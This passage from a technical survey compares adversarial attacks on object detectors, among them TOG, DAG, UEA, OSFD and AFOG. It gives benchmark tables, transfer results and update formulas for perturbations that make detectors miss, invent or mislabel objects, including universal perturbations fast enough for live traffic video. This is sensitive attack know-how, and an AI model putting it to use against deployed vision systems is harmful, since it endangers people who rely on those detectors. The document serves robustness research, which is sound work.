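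### Changing labels while keeping the boxes

For mislabeling, the attacker keeps the detected boxes in the list but replaces their labels. The objectness and box parts of the loss then hold the boxes in place, while the class part raises the new label's score and lowers the old one's.

Chow and colleagues choose the new label in two ways. The most-likely (ML) attack uses the class with the second-highest probability on the clean image, and the least-likely (LL) attack uses the class with the lowest. In their example, SSD300 detects a person on a bicycle. It reports a dog on a horse after the ML attack and two buses after the LL attack, both with at least 95 percent confidence.

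The LL attack, which aims for the least likely label, reached its target less reliably than the ML attack. In July, fewer than 80 percent of objects ended up with the LL attack's target label, but nearly all of them lost their correct label, so the attack still destroyed the detector's accuracy.

Yet the ML attack leaves a higher mAP on every detector tested in April. One possible reason is that the detector's second choice is sometimes correct. If a detector mistakes a cat for a dog and its second choice is "cat", the ML attack corrects the mistake. The other attack targets the least likely class, which is almost never the right one. The gap between the two attacks is largest on COCO, where YOLOv3 makes more mistakes even before an attack. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

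### Detectors with and without an RPN

TOG treats the detector as a function from an image to a loss. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the loss to the pixels through whatever layers lie between them, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the detector uses region proposals or where it computes them. The gradient passes through a single network in YOLOv3 and can pass through both the region proposal network and the second stage in Faster R-CNN.

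SSD has no objectness score, so TOG has to use the class scores. In July, Chow and colleagues also attacked a two-phase detector, Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone. Its mAP fell from 67.37 on clean images to 0.14 under vanishing, 1.24 under fabrication, 2.14 under ML mislabeling and 1.44 under LL mislabeling. Nguyen and colleagues list TOG as an attack on one-phase detectors only, which matches the April experiments but not the July ones.

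The vanishing attack lowers Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.14, further than damage to the RPN's ranking alone would suggest. The objectness loss belongs to the RPN, so lowering it mainly removes the difference between good and bad regions. When Ren and colleagues passed 100 randomly chosen regions to the second stage, their detector still had an mAP of 44.6. The perturbation must therefore also damage the second stage, which would be unsurprising because both stages use features from the same backbone.

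### Results from April 2020

Chow and colleagues tested four detectors on the full VOC test set and one on COCO. The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100. Darknet53 and MobileNetV1 are the backbones of the YOLOv3 models.

| Dataset and detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabeling (ML) | Mislabeling (LL) | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
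| VOC, YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1) | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 | 20.44 |
| VOC, SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 31.80 |
| VOC, SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 | 46.17 |
| COCO, YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 | 12.73 |

Every detector's mAP falls to 9.90 or less when the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. A plot for YOLOv3 with MobileNetV1 shows the AP of all 20 VOC classes falling to small values or close to zero.

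The attacks reach these scores in different ways. Vanishing and universal attacks lower recall, because the detector no longer finds the objects. Fabrication lowers precision, because false boxes outnumber the true ones. Chow and colleagues also attribute the effect of mislabeling to lower precision, but mislabeling lowers recall too. If the detector labels a person as a dog, it reports a dog that isn't there and misses the person. Nguyen and colleagues associate this kind of attack with more false positives and more false negatives.

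SSD resists vanishing attacks better than YOLOv3, though this may be partly due to how each detector is configured. Chow and colleagues kept each detector's default configuration, and SSD's designers used a confidence threshold of 0.01. If the evaluation kept that value, an SSD box with a confidence of 0.02 would still count toward mAP. The attacker also has to lower just one objectness score per candidate in YOLOv3, while in SSD the background class has to overtake every object class.

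A low mAP alone can't confirm that objects vanished, so Chow and colleagues counted the objects that three detectors reported at a range of confidence thresholds. The vanishing attack lowered the count at every threshold, and the fabrication attack raised it sharply. Under mislabeling, the count stayed almost the same as on clean images. Each attack therefore causes the type of error it was designed to cause, regardless of the threshold chosen.

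The attacks also differ slightly in speed. In July, vanishing took 0.37 seconds per image on YOLOv3 with MobileNetV1, including detection, and fabrication took 0.57. The two attacks use the same loss with opposite signs, so the vanishing attack probably reaches its goal earlier and stops. Nguyen and colleagues put the minimum frame rate for monitoring traffic at 10 frames per second, which leaves 0.1 seconds per frame. Both attacks were therefore too slow to compute a new perturbation for every frame of live traffic video on the graphics card Chow and colleagues used.

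### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes it in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains that their algorithm goes through a set of training images and pushes each one toward the classifier's decision boundary. It adds up the changes, projecting the total back within the size limit after each addition. Perturbations limited to 4 percent of the images' norm fooled leading classifiers on about 80 percent of images or more.

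TOG-universal applies a similar procedure to the vanishing attack. It starts with a perturbation η and a training image x. The attacker finds an additional change Δη that moves the detector toward reporting no objects on x + η, and then updates the perturbation:

$$\eta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(\eta_t + \Delta\eta_t,\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon)$$

The attacker then moves on to the next image with the updated perturbation. Training ends when a chosen percentage of the objects in the training images have vanished, or after a maximum number of passes over the images.

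Chow and colleagues used 12,800 training images, at most 50 passes over them, a learning rate of 0.0001 and the same perturbation budget as for the other attacks. At that learning rate, each update changes a pixel value by a tiny fraction of a brightness level, so no single image has much influence. A pixel value needs about 310 updates in the same direction to reach its limit.

Training the universal perturbation for YOLOv3 with MobileNetV1 took 8 hours. Applying it takes 0.00136 seconds per image, because the attacker only has to add it to the image. The ordinary vanishing attack takes 0.37 seconds per image, so in 8 hours it could process about 78,000 images, or a little over two hours of video at 10 frames per second. The universal attack saves computation only when the attacker has more images than that, but unlike the ordinary attack, it works in real time.

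DAG's shuffling control left open whether a perturbation needs to line up with the objects in the photograph, and the success of the universal attack helps answer this. TOG-universal isn't aligned with any particular photograph, yet it lowers the Darknet53 model from 83.43 to 14.16 on images that weren't used to train the perturbation. Texture and position within the frame must be enough to cause much of the drop, at least for a perturbation trained for this purpose.

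*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes universal perturbations to geometric properties that the decision boundaries of deep networks share. It concludes that universality is a basic property of adversarial examples and doesn't depend on a specific architecture. The TOG results support only part of this claim. The universal attack damages all five detectors, but the amount of damage depends on the architecture. On VOC, the two YOLOv3 models keep 17 and 28 percent of their clean mAP, while SSD300 keeps 41 percent and SSD512 keeps 58 percent. These four detectors rank in the same order under the ordinary vanishing attack, which computes a separate perturbation for each image.

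The universal attack is weaker because it applies one pattern to images with different gradients. In the toy case, suppose all the weights have the same size and a universal pattern moves 75 percent of the pixel values in the best direction for a given image. The other 25 percent move in the wrong direction and cancel a third of the gain. The logit then falls by 2.4 instead of 4.8, and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.63 instead of 0.13. The detector might still find the object in this image but miss it in another where the pattern fits better.

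Nguyen and colleagues note that an attacker can recover some of this loss by fine-tuning a universal perturbation for each image, though that gives up part of the speed and requires access to the model again. They also point out that attackers usually train universal perturbations on images similar to the test images. This is true of TOG, whose training and test images come from the same dataset. Chow and colleagues don't report how well a perturbation trained on VOC photographs would work on different images, such as footage from a traffic camera.

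Other universal attacks on detectors also build up a perturbation image by image, but with different losses. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes one called Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS). For each training image, U-DOS searches for an addition to the perturbation that makes the detector miss every object. The paper's experiments dropped a term that raised the probability of the background class, because some detectors have no background class.

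Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, average the gradient over all the frames of a video clip before each update. Using one fixed pattern for the whole clip also avoids the flicker that tends to appear when perturbations are computed separately for each frame. Their loss also penalizes the perturbation's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). This penalty favors simple, repeated structures and concentrates the changes in the background. The perturbation only has to work on the frames of one video, which is a narrower goal than TOG's.

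### Whether the universal attack is black-box

In April, Chow and colleagues called TOG-universal a black-box attack because the attacker can add the finished perturbation to any input without querying the detector. But training the perturbation takes thousands of gradients from the victim detector, and they trained a separate perturbation for each victim in their table. An attacker without the victim's weights couldn't have produced the 14.16 for YOLOv3 or any other result in the universal column.

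TOG-universal needs white-box access to the detector during training and no access afterwards. Xiao and colleagues call this "semi-whitebox" in their work on AdvGAN, and that term suits TOG-universal better than "white-box". Someone who downloads a public detector can train a perturbation on it and use that perturbation against any camera system that runs the same weights. A company that keeps its weights secret isn't exposed to this attack unless a perturbation trained on another detector also works on the company's detector.

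In July, Chow and colleagues used "black-box" only for transfer to other models. The April paper gives one example of such transfer for the universal attack, in which a perturbation trained on SSD300 also disrupted three other detectors on the photograph of the person on the bicycle. That example meets the July definition, but one photograph is little evidence of how often the transfer succeeds.

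## The four attacks compared on one detector and transferred to others

In July 2020, Chow and colleagues ran DAG, RAP, UEA and their own attack, TOG, on the same detector, a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone and an input of 600 by 600 pixels. The detector scores 67.37 mAP on the clean VOC test images. They used the untargeted version of TOG because they class the other three attacks as untargeted. The times below include both computing the perturbation and running the detector, which takes 0.14 seconds by itself.

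| Attack | Adversarial mAP | Seconds per image | Largest change to any value (L∞) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 | 0.031 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 0.024 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 0.082 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 0.343 | 0.652 |

Chow and colleagues conclude that TOG is the most powerful of the four. It leaves the lowest mAP, but the table is a poor basis for ranking the attacks.

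### Unequal budgets and an enlarged image

On a scale of 256 brightness levels, the largest change to any pixel value was about 6 levels for DAG, 8 for TOG, 21 for RAP and 87 for UEA. Only TOG limits how much each value can change.

The typical change differs even more. The L2 distances that Chow and colleagues report correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 5 levels for TOG, just under 1 for RAP and a fifth of a level for DAG. TOG beats DAG by less than one mAP point with a perturbation more than 20 times as large. DAG stops as soon as it has misclassified every proposal, whereas TOG's first step moves almost every value by 2 levels. DAG does far more damage relative to the size of its perturbation, but these results don't show which attack would do more damage at equal size, because Chow and colleagues didn't run TOG with a smaller budget or DAG with a larger one.

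The top three scores are also too close to zero to separate the attacks. The same paper's table of results at different resolutions gives 2.84 for DAG on this detector instead of 3.56, with the same 600 by 600 input. Chow and colleagues don't explain this 0.72-point difference, which is most of the 0.92-point gap between TOG and DAG. TOG's vanishing attack lowers the score to 0.14, so changing the loss within TOG makes a larger difference than switching from DAG to TOG.

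UEA's score is hard to interpret because its generator outputs images of 300 by 300 pixels, which Chow and colleagues had to enlarge to fit this detector. When they ran the same Faster R-CNN on 300 by 300 images, UEA lowered its mAP from 65.33 to 3.86, about as low as DAG and RAP get. UEA's changes to the image are still much more visible. Its SSIM of 0.652 is even lower than the 0.81 that Wei and colleagues measured for their 2018 version.

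The times also need careful interpretation. UEA's 0.17 seconds is mostly detection. The generator takes about 0.03 seconds, and its training time is not included. TOG takes ten steps per image. Chow and colleagues say that RAP and DAG need more than 30, but RAP originally always ran for 210, so Chow and colleagues may not have used the original set-up.

A fairer test would run every attack at the detector's own resolution and at several perturbation sizes, then plot mAP against distortion. Li, Tian and colleagues did this for RAP's single and summed perturbations, but the 2020 comparison has only one point per attack.

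### What happens when the image changes size

UEA's result matters in practice to any attacker who doesn't know the victim's input size. Many systems rescale an image before detection, which can damage a perturbation even if the network's weights are the same ones the attacker used. Chow and colleagues tested this by running the same Faster R-CNN at six input sizes. They created the TOG, RAP and DAG images at 600 by 600 and the UEA images at 300 by 300.

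| Input size | Clean | TOG | UEA | RAP | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 65.33 | 50.15 | 3.86 | 58.45 | 62.89 |
| 400 | 67.85 | 29.50 | 11.88 | 54.32 | 59.82 |
| 500 | 68.00 | 15.07 | 18.61 | 56.96 | 46.58 |
| 600 | 67.37 | 2.64 | 18.07 | 4.78 | 2.84 |
| 700 | 67.91 | 6.84 | 16.32 | 53.21 | 30.96 |
| 800 | 67.76 | 3.86 | 17.34 | 50.12 | 13.75 |

Enlarging an image preserves more of the attack than shrinking it. After TOG, for example, the detector scores 6.84 at 700 pixels and 15.07 at 500. Chow and colleagues resized images with nearest-neighbor interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a copy of the closest old one. Shrinking an image from 600 to 300 pixels a side therefore discards three quarters of the pixels, along with their share of the perturbation, while enlarging it from 600 to 800 keeps every pixel and repeats some.

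YOLOv3 behaves the same way. TOG images created at 416 by 416 pixels reduce the Darknet53 model's mAP to 0.56. The mAP is 25.26 when the images are shrunk to 352 pixels a side, and 12.16 when they are enlarged to 480. Even at 25.26, the model has lost more than two thirds of its clean mAP.

RAP is much more fragile. Any resizing returns the detector to at least 50 mAP, even though RAP's typical pixel change is several times DAG's. A perturbation's survival therefore can't depend only on its size. It can't depend only on the amount of rescaling either, since TOG and DAG both do more damage at 800 pixels than at 700. Chow and colleagues don't discuss this difference, which may have to do with how the repeated pixels line up with the network's filters.

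The experiments resized images with nearest-neighbor interpolation because it was found to preserve the malicious pattern better. Many image pipelines instead blend neighboring pixels when they resize, which would smooth out fine patterns, so all four attacks would probably be less effective there than the table suggests.

### Transfer from one detector to another

Chow and colleagues also tested each set of perturbed images on detectors other than the one whose gradients were used to make it. The rows below give the source of the perturbation, and the columns give each victim detector's mAP under attack. YOLOv3-D uses a Darknet53 backbone, YOLOv3-M uses MobileNetV1, and the other three detectors use VGG16.

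| Attack and source | YOLOv3-D | YOLOv3-M | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| TOG, YOLOv3-D | 0.56 | 60.13 | 72.70 | 73.86 | 55.57 |
| TOG, YOLOv3-M | 74.62 | 0.43 | 73.27 | 75.27 | 59.1 |
| TOG, SSD300 | 56.87 | 42.85 | 0.86 | 38.79 | 50.36 |
| TOG, SSD512 | 56.21 | 46.00 | 58.00 | 0.74 | 35.98 |
| TOG, Faster R-CNN | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 | 2.64 |
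| UEA, Faster R-CNN | 51.92 | 31.88 | 47.08 | 47.66 | 18.07 |
| RAP, Faster R-CNN | 81.80 | 69.45 | 75.77 | 76.84 | 4.78 |
| DAG, Faster R-CNN | 81.21 | 70.37 | 75.15 | 78.38 | 3.56 |

In the 2020 comparison, UEA is the weakest of the four attacks on Faster R-CNN but transfers best to SSD300, lowering its score from 76.11 to 47.08. TOG images made on Faster R-CNN lower that score only to 75.80, and RAP and DAG also barely transfer.

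How well TOG's attacks transfer depends heavily on the detector used to make the images. Images made on either SSD model lower every other detector's score, and those made on SSD512 nearly halve Faster R-CNN's. Images made on Faster R-CNN lower SSD512's score by less than two points. Because the damage is so much greater in one direction, the two detectors can't simply be said to share a weakness.

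Part of the asymmetry may come from resizing. The five detectors take inputs of 300, 416, 512 and 600 pixels a side, so almost every transfer also changes the image's size. Faster R-CNN has the largest input, so its perturbations always shrink when transferred. Even Faster R-CNN, whose gradients produced the DAG images, still scores 62.89 out of 65.33 when they are shrunk to 300 pixels, so they were unlikely to harm SSD300. Transfer between the two SSD models fits this explanation, since it is stronger when the image grows from 300 to 512 pixels than when it shrinks.

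SSD512 gives a fairer test of transfer from Faster R-CNN because the image shrinks less. At 500 pixels, the TOG images still reduce Faster R-CNN to 15.07, so most of the attack survives shrinking by about this much. But SSD512 drops only from 79.83 to 78.09, so the perturbation doesn't work on SSD512 even when largely intact, although both detectors use a VGG16 backbone.

An attack that transfers to another detector may cause a different error from the one the attacker wanted. Chow and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a person and a bicycle, using attacks generated on SSD300. On SSD512, the vanishing attack still hides both objects and the fabrication attack still adds many false boxes. But the attack meant to relabel both objects with their least likely class adds false objects instead, and the most-likely version has no effect. This example shows why mAP alone is a weak measure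 of a targeted transfer attack, although one photograph can't show how often the error changes in transfer.

### The dispute over UEA's transfer

Wei and colleagues argue that UEA transfers to SSD because the attack disrupts VGG16 features and SSD also uses VGG16 as its backbone. Chow and colleagues give the same explanation when they describe the attack, but they attribute their own results to UEA's "high distortion cost".

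These results count against the shared VGG16 backbone as the main cause of the transfer. If it were the main cause, UEA should hurt the two SSD models most, because they use VGG16. UEA removes 38 percent of SSD300's mAP and 40 percent of SSD512's, but it also removes 38 percent from YOLOv3 with Darknet53 and 56 percent from YOLOv3 with MobileNetV1, neither of which uses VGG16.

But that doesn't establish that distortion is responsible. UEA is also the only one of the four attacks that directly targets the backbone's features. It has an advantage in resolution too, because its images fit SSD300 exactly and only need enlarging for the other detectors, while the other three attacks' images have to be shrunk.

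An experiment could separate these explanations by scaling the UEA and TOG perturbations to the same root-mean-square size, preparing both at the victim's own resolution, and testing them on detectors that differ only in backbone, such as SSD with VGG16 and SSD with ResNet-50. If UEA kept its lead only on the VGG16 version, Wei and colleagues would be right. If the lead disappeared on both, perturbation size would have caused it. If the lead remained on both, that would mean disrupting features works across backbones. The experiment should also include UEA perturbations with their rows and columns shuffled, as in the control for DAG, because changes of up to 87 levels might do some harm as plain noise.

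The *TransRPN* experiments come close to this test. Every perturbation had the same limit, and the feature attack still transferred far better than the attack on objectness scores, even to a YOLOv3 with a different backbone. This suggests that disrupting features itself helps an attack transfer. UEA's large perturbations presumably help too, but the 2020 table can't show by how much.

### Shared training data among YOLO models

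Detectors can also share training images. Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects transfer, using pictures of ships, in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*. They trained a larger and a smaller version each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on every combination of three public datasets, which produced 42 detectors. They then made TOG-fabrication images with each detector and tested them on all 42, for a total of 1,764 attacks, using TOG's usual budget of 8 levels and ten steps. All the detectors used the same input size, so resizing doesn't complicate the results.

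The attacks did the most damage when the source and the victim were the same detector. YOLOv3-tiny was the worst source across all the attacks. When the source and victim shared training images, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were the best sources. But when they shared none, Manasut and colleagues found no significant difference between the six models (p = 0.76). The choice of YOLO version therefore seems to matter only if the attacker has some of the victim's training data.

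Detectors trained on all three datasets made better sources than those trained on one (p = 0.03). But their training sets always share images with the victim's, so the experiment can't show whether this advantage would remain without overlap. Among pairs with no shared images, sources trained on two datasets were not significantly better than those trained on one (p = 0.22). A larger training set may therefore help mainly because it is more likely to include the victim's data. The content of the images still matters, since even without overlap, the attack's strength depended on which dataset the source was trained on.

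The statistical tests behind these findings assume that the attacks are independent, but the 294 attacks from each YOLO version come from only seven trained detectors, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The paper also swaps two counts when it compares models with and without shared data. The design yields 432 pairs without shared data and 1,332 with it, as a later test in the paper confirms. The conclusions fit the corrected counts, so the swap is probably only an error in the text.

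The researchers merged all vessel types in the datasets into one class, so a detector cannot assign a ship the wrong class, and the results cover only false and missed ships. This setup suits a fabrication attack, but transfer could differ between detectors with 20 or 80 classes.

### The same limit for every attack

In a survey first posted in 2024, Nguyen and colleagues compared TOG and two newer attacks under the same limits of 10 brightness levels and at most ten steps. They ran the attacks on the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017 against Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and YOLOv3 with Darknet53.

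Both newer attacks aim to change an object's label and can combine several source detectors. Context-aware transfer (CAT) also changes the labels of objects that usually appear alongside the target. EBAD, the attack from *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, adjusts the weight it gives to each source detector. The table gives the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 after ten steps.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN (58.1 clean) | Seconds | YOLOv3 (52.8 clean) | Seconds |
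|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 25.8 | 3.86 | 21.7 | 0.85 |
| TOG, vanishing | 40.2 | 6.94 | 32.1 | 1.16 |
| EBAD, one source | 45.1 | 20.03 | 41.2 | 7.65 |
| EBAD, two sources | 45.0 | 32.32 | 42.4 | 27.27 |
| CAT, two sources | 48.4 | 28.55 | 44.3 | 28.55 |

The attacks also distort images by similar amounts. Their peak signal-to-noise ratios correspond to typical changes of 5.5 to 6.6 levels, so this comparison is much fairer than the one from 2020. TOG clearly lowers mAP the most, but it has an advantage on this measure. Its untargeted version raises the detector's whole loss, while CAT and EBAD try to change labels in a particular way and may succeed without lowering mAP much.

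The ranking of the attacks also depends on the number of steps. After one step, untargeted TOG leaves Faster R-CNN at 48.3 mAP, while single-source EBAD leaves it at 44.0. EBAD then gets slightly weaker with more steps. Nguyen and colleagues observed that its average perturbation starts at the limit of 10 levels and later shrinks to about 5, which makes the attack less visible but no more harmful to mAP.

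They also tested two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, without the 10-level limit because it would have disabled them. DPatch lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 6 percent in ten steps. Its designers let it run for thousands of steps, so the shared ten-step limit, though fair for the other comparisons, is rather unfair to DPatch.

TOG's results are much weaker here than in its designers' own tests. Chow and colleagues reduced a COCO-trained YOLOv3 from 54.16 to 3.52 in ten steps, while Nguyen and colleagues reduced theirs only to 21.7 with a slightly larger budget. Both groups used COCO, so the dataset can't explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues used TOG's published description to rewrite it for a different software framework, and they warn that their results may differ from the originals. A different step size could also matter, but they don't report theirs.

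The experiment doesn't include DAG, RAP or UEA, so it can't confirm or overturn the 2020 ranking. Nguyen and colleagues state that DAG and UEA need more than 30 queries and still do worse than TOG, but they cite earlier work for this instead of running the attacks. The query count is also wrong for UEA, whose generator needs only one pass per image.

### How much a shared backbone is worth at a fixed budget

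The survey provides better evidence on shared backbones. Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD and 500 COCO images to test every pairing of seven detectors, four of which have a ResNet-50 backbone. When one of those four is the victim, attacks built on detectors that share its backbone lower its mAP by 9.9 percent on average, compared with 7.9 percent for attacks built on the other detectors. RetinaNet accounts for most of the difference. For the detection transformer DETR, a shared backbone gives no advantage.

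Ordinary noise may account for most of this damage. In a separate experiment, random changes of up to 10 levels lowered the mAP of the same four detectors by 4.4 to 5.9 percent. A transferred attack that lowers the mAP of FCOS (a detector that works without anchors) by about 7 percent therefore does only a little more harm than noise within the same limit. The shuffled DAG perturbations did far less damage than the random changes, but they were also much fainter.

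In these pairings, a detector's resistance to direct attack was also a poor predictor of its resistance to transferred attacks. YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost 43 percent of its mAP when the attacker had its gradients, the most of any detector, but only 4.4 percent on average when the adversarial images were made against other detectors, the least of any.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested attack images made using groups of source detectors on a wider range of victim detectors. The score of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 fell by 15 percent with two sources and by 23 percent with four varied ones. With two sources, its score fell by 27 percent for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and by 13.5 percent for those larger than 96 by 96. An average over all sizes can therefore greatly understate how much an attack impairs the detection of distant pedestrians or signs.

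### The 2026 benchmark

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) handles the budget problem differently. It mostly keeps each attack's recommended settings and measures how much the finished images changed. The measurement was necessary because ε means different things in different attacks. In EBAD, ε limits the total change, while in CAT, which the paper calls CAA, it limits each step. In a third attack, OSFD, the largest change was 7 when ε was set to 5.

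Besides L2, L∞ and SSIM, Winter and colleagues used LPIPS, which runs both images through an image-classification network and measures the distance between the internal features. They found that LPIPS matched what they could see better than L∞ did. OSFD had the smallest L∞ change of all, at 7 levels, but its LPIPS distance was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD, which had an L∞ change of 10 levels. Attacks held to the same L∞ limit, as in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, therefore may not be equally visible. Winter and colleagues suggest that changes are hard to see below an LPIPS distance of 0.2 and visible above 0.3, though they base this on looking at the images themselves, not on a study with viewers.

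Their other two new measures separate the types of error. The first is average precision with all classes merged, which ignores wrong labels and measures only whether the detector finds the objects. The second is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. EBAD lowered YOLOv3's score by 20 percent on the first and by 51 percent on the second, as expected from an attack on labels.

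The benchmark covers four attacks and seven detectors, with all the detectors trained on COCO and tested on VOC 2007. OSFD suppresses the features that matter most to a detector and amplifies the features near them. PhantomSponges is a universal perturbation designed to add false boxes while keeping the true ones. CAA and EBAD used both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as sources, with ε set to 30, and EBAD also refined its images using feedback from YOLOv3. The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost.

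| Victim and backbone | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
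| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD is by far the strongest attack on detectors whose gradients it didn't use, and its L∞ change is smaller than that of EBAD or CAA. It takes 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA. PhantomSponges looks weak partly because low-ranked false boxes barely lower mAP.

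These results can't be combined with those of Nguyen and colleagues. With a pixel limit of 10 levels, EBAD removed 71 percent of YOLOv3's mAP in the benchmark but about 22 percent in the survey. The groups used different test images and limits on the number of steps. Such settings evidently affect an attack's score even when its name, its pixel limit and the victim's architecture are the same.

Winter and colleagues left out TOG because it transferred badly in their preliminary test. Untargeted TOG lowered the score of its own YOLOv3 from 78.72 to 1.88, which supports the 2020 claim that it is devastating with full access. The same images lowered another YOLOv3 implementation only from 75.84 to 59.47. Excluding TOG from a test of transfer was sensible, but the benchmark therefore can't show whether it is still the strongest attack when the attacker has the victim's weights. The vanishing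 attack left TOG's own YOLOv3 at 17.22, compared with 0.32 in 2020, and Winter and colleagues don't explain why it was less effective.

They didn't run DAG, RAP or UEA either, so neither later evaluation settles the 2020 ranking of the four attacks. UEA's lead in transfer does have a modern parallel. OSFD also attacks features, and it leads the benchmark by a wide margin without changing any pixel value by as much as 87 levels.

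The OSFD columns give some support to Wei and colleagues on shared backbones. Images made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 do the most damage to FCOS and DETR, which have the same backbone. The shared backbone adds only about 4 to 8 points, though, because both detectors lose nearly 90 percent or more of their mAP whichever source the attacker uses. The effect is larger for DINO, a recent detection transformer. It loses 40 percent of its mAP to images from Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller version of DINO's, compared with 27 percent from YOLOv3 and 15 percent from Faster R-CNN. DINO still keeps more of its accuracy than any other detector in the benchmark, and none of the four attacks used a detection transformer as its source.

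## Gradient attacks on transformer detectors

A detection transformer does not generate the region proposals that DAG, RAP and UEA rely on, and it predicts far fewer candidate boxes than the detectors TOG was designed to attack. Attackers can still use the gradient of its overall loss, and newer attacks also target its attention layers or its final boxes.

### How a detection transformer produces boxes

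A detection transformer such as DETR usually starts with a backbone, like other detectors. It treats each cell of the backbone's feature grid as a "token" (a list of numbers), adds information about the cell's position, and passes the tokens through a stack of encoder layers (six in DETR).

Each encoder layer uses attention to mix information between tokens. For token t, it computes a raw score, or logit, z for every token s in the image. Softmax turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values v that the tokens supply:

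$$A_{ts} = \frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_{s'} e^{z_{ts'}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s$$

A token on an elephant's ear can therefore use information from any other part of the elephant, however far away it is in the image. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own weights.

The decoder then produces the boxes from a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. Each query uses the encoder's output to produce one box with one label, which may be "no object". Training matches each real object to exactly one query and penalizes any other query that detects the same object. The network therefore learns not to output duplicates, so most of these detectors don't need NMS, although DETA, a later design, uses it again.

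Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation. Doubling the height and width of the grid gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many logits. Deformable DETR and its successors, including DINO, instead use deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few locations. The network predicts both the locations and their weights from the token itself.

Detection transformers have no NMS or RPN, so attacks that overload or mislead NMS, or that target an RPN, don't apply to them. TOG's general update rule still applies, because detection transformers are also trained with a loss that compares their output with a list of objects.

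### Standard attacks on DETR

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, tested three attacks from image classification on four versions of DETR. They used only the classification part of the loss. DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone scores 42.0 mAP on clean COCO images. The COCO scores below are averages over IoU thresholds unless a single threshold is given.

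A single signed gradient step of about 8 brightness levels lowered that score to 32.7, and one of about 13 levels lowered it to 29.3. Ten steps, with the total change limited to 10 levels, lowered it to 9.5. As with convolutional detectors, recomputing the gradient lowers the score more than taking a larger step does.

Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for DETR. During training, DETR makes a prediction after every decoder layer, and each prediction has its own loss. The attack targets the classes and also uses the sum of the box and overlap losses from all of these layers. After 200 steps, it reduced the ResNet-50 version to 8.4 and the largest version from 44.9 to 3.4. On driving images from the KITTI dataset, it did less damage than the simpler ten-step attack, so the extra losses don't always help.

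### AFOG and its attention map

*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin et al., 2025) proposed the Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient (AFOG). The "attention" in the name is a map of per-pixel weights that AFOG multiplies by the perturbation. This map is separate from the detector's attention layers, so AFOG also runs on detectors that have none.

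If A is the map and P the perturbation, the attacked image at step k is

$$x'_k = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x + A_k \odot P_k\right]$$

where ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication and Π again keeps the image within the budget. Every weight in A starts at 1, and P starts as random noise within the budget. The loss L adds up the errors in the boxes and the class labels, using the detector's output on the clean image as the truth. With L defined so that it grows with the detector's error, both A and P move uphill:

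$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \alpha_A\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right), \qquad P_{k+1} = P_k + \alpha_P\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_k}\right)$$

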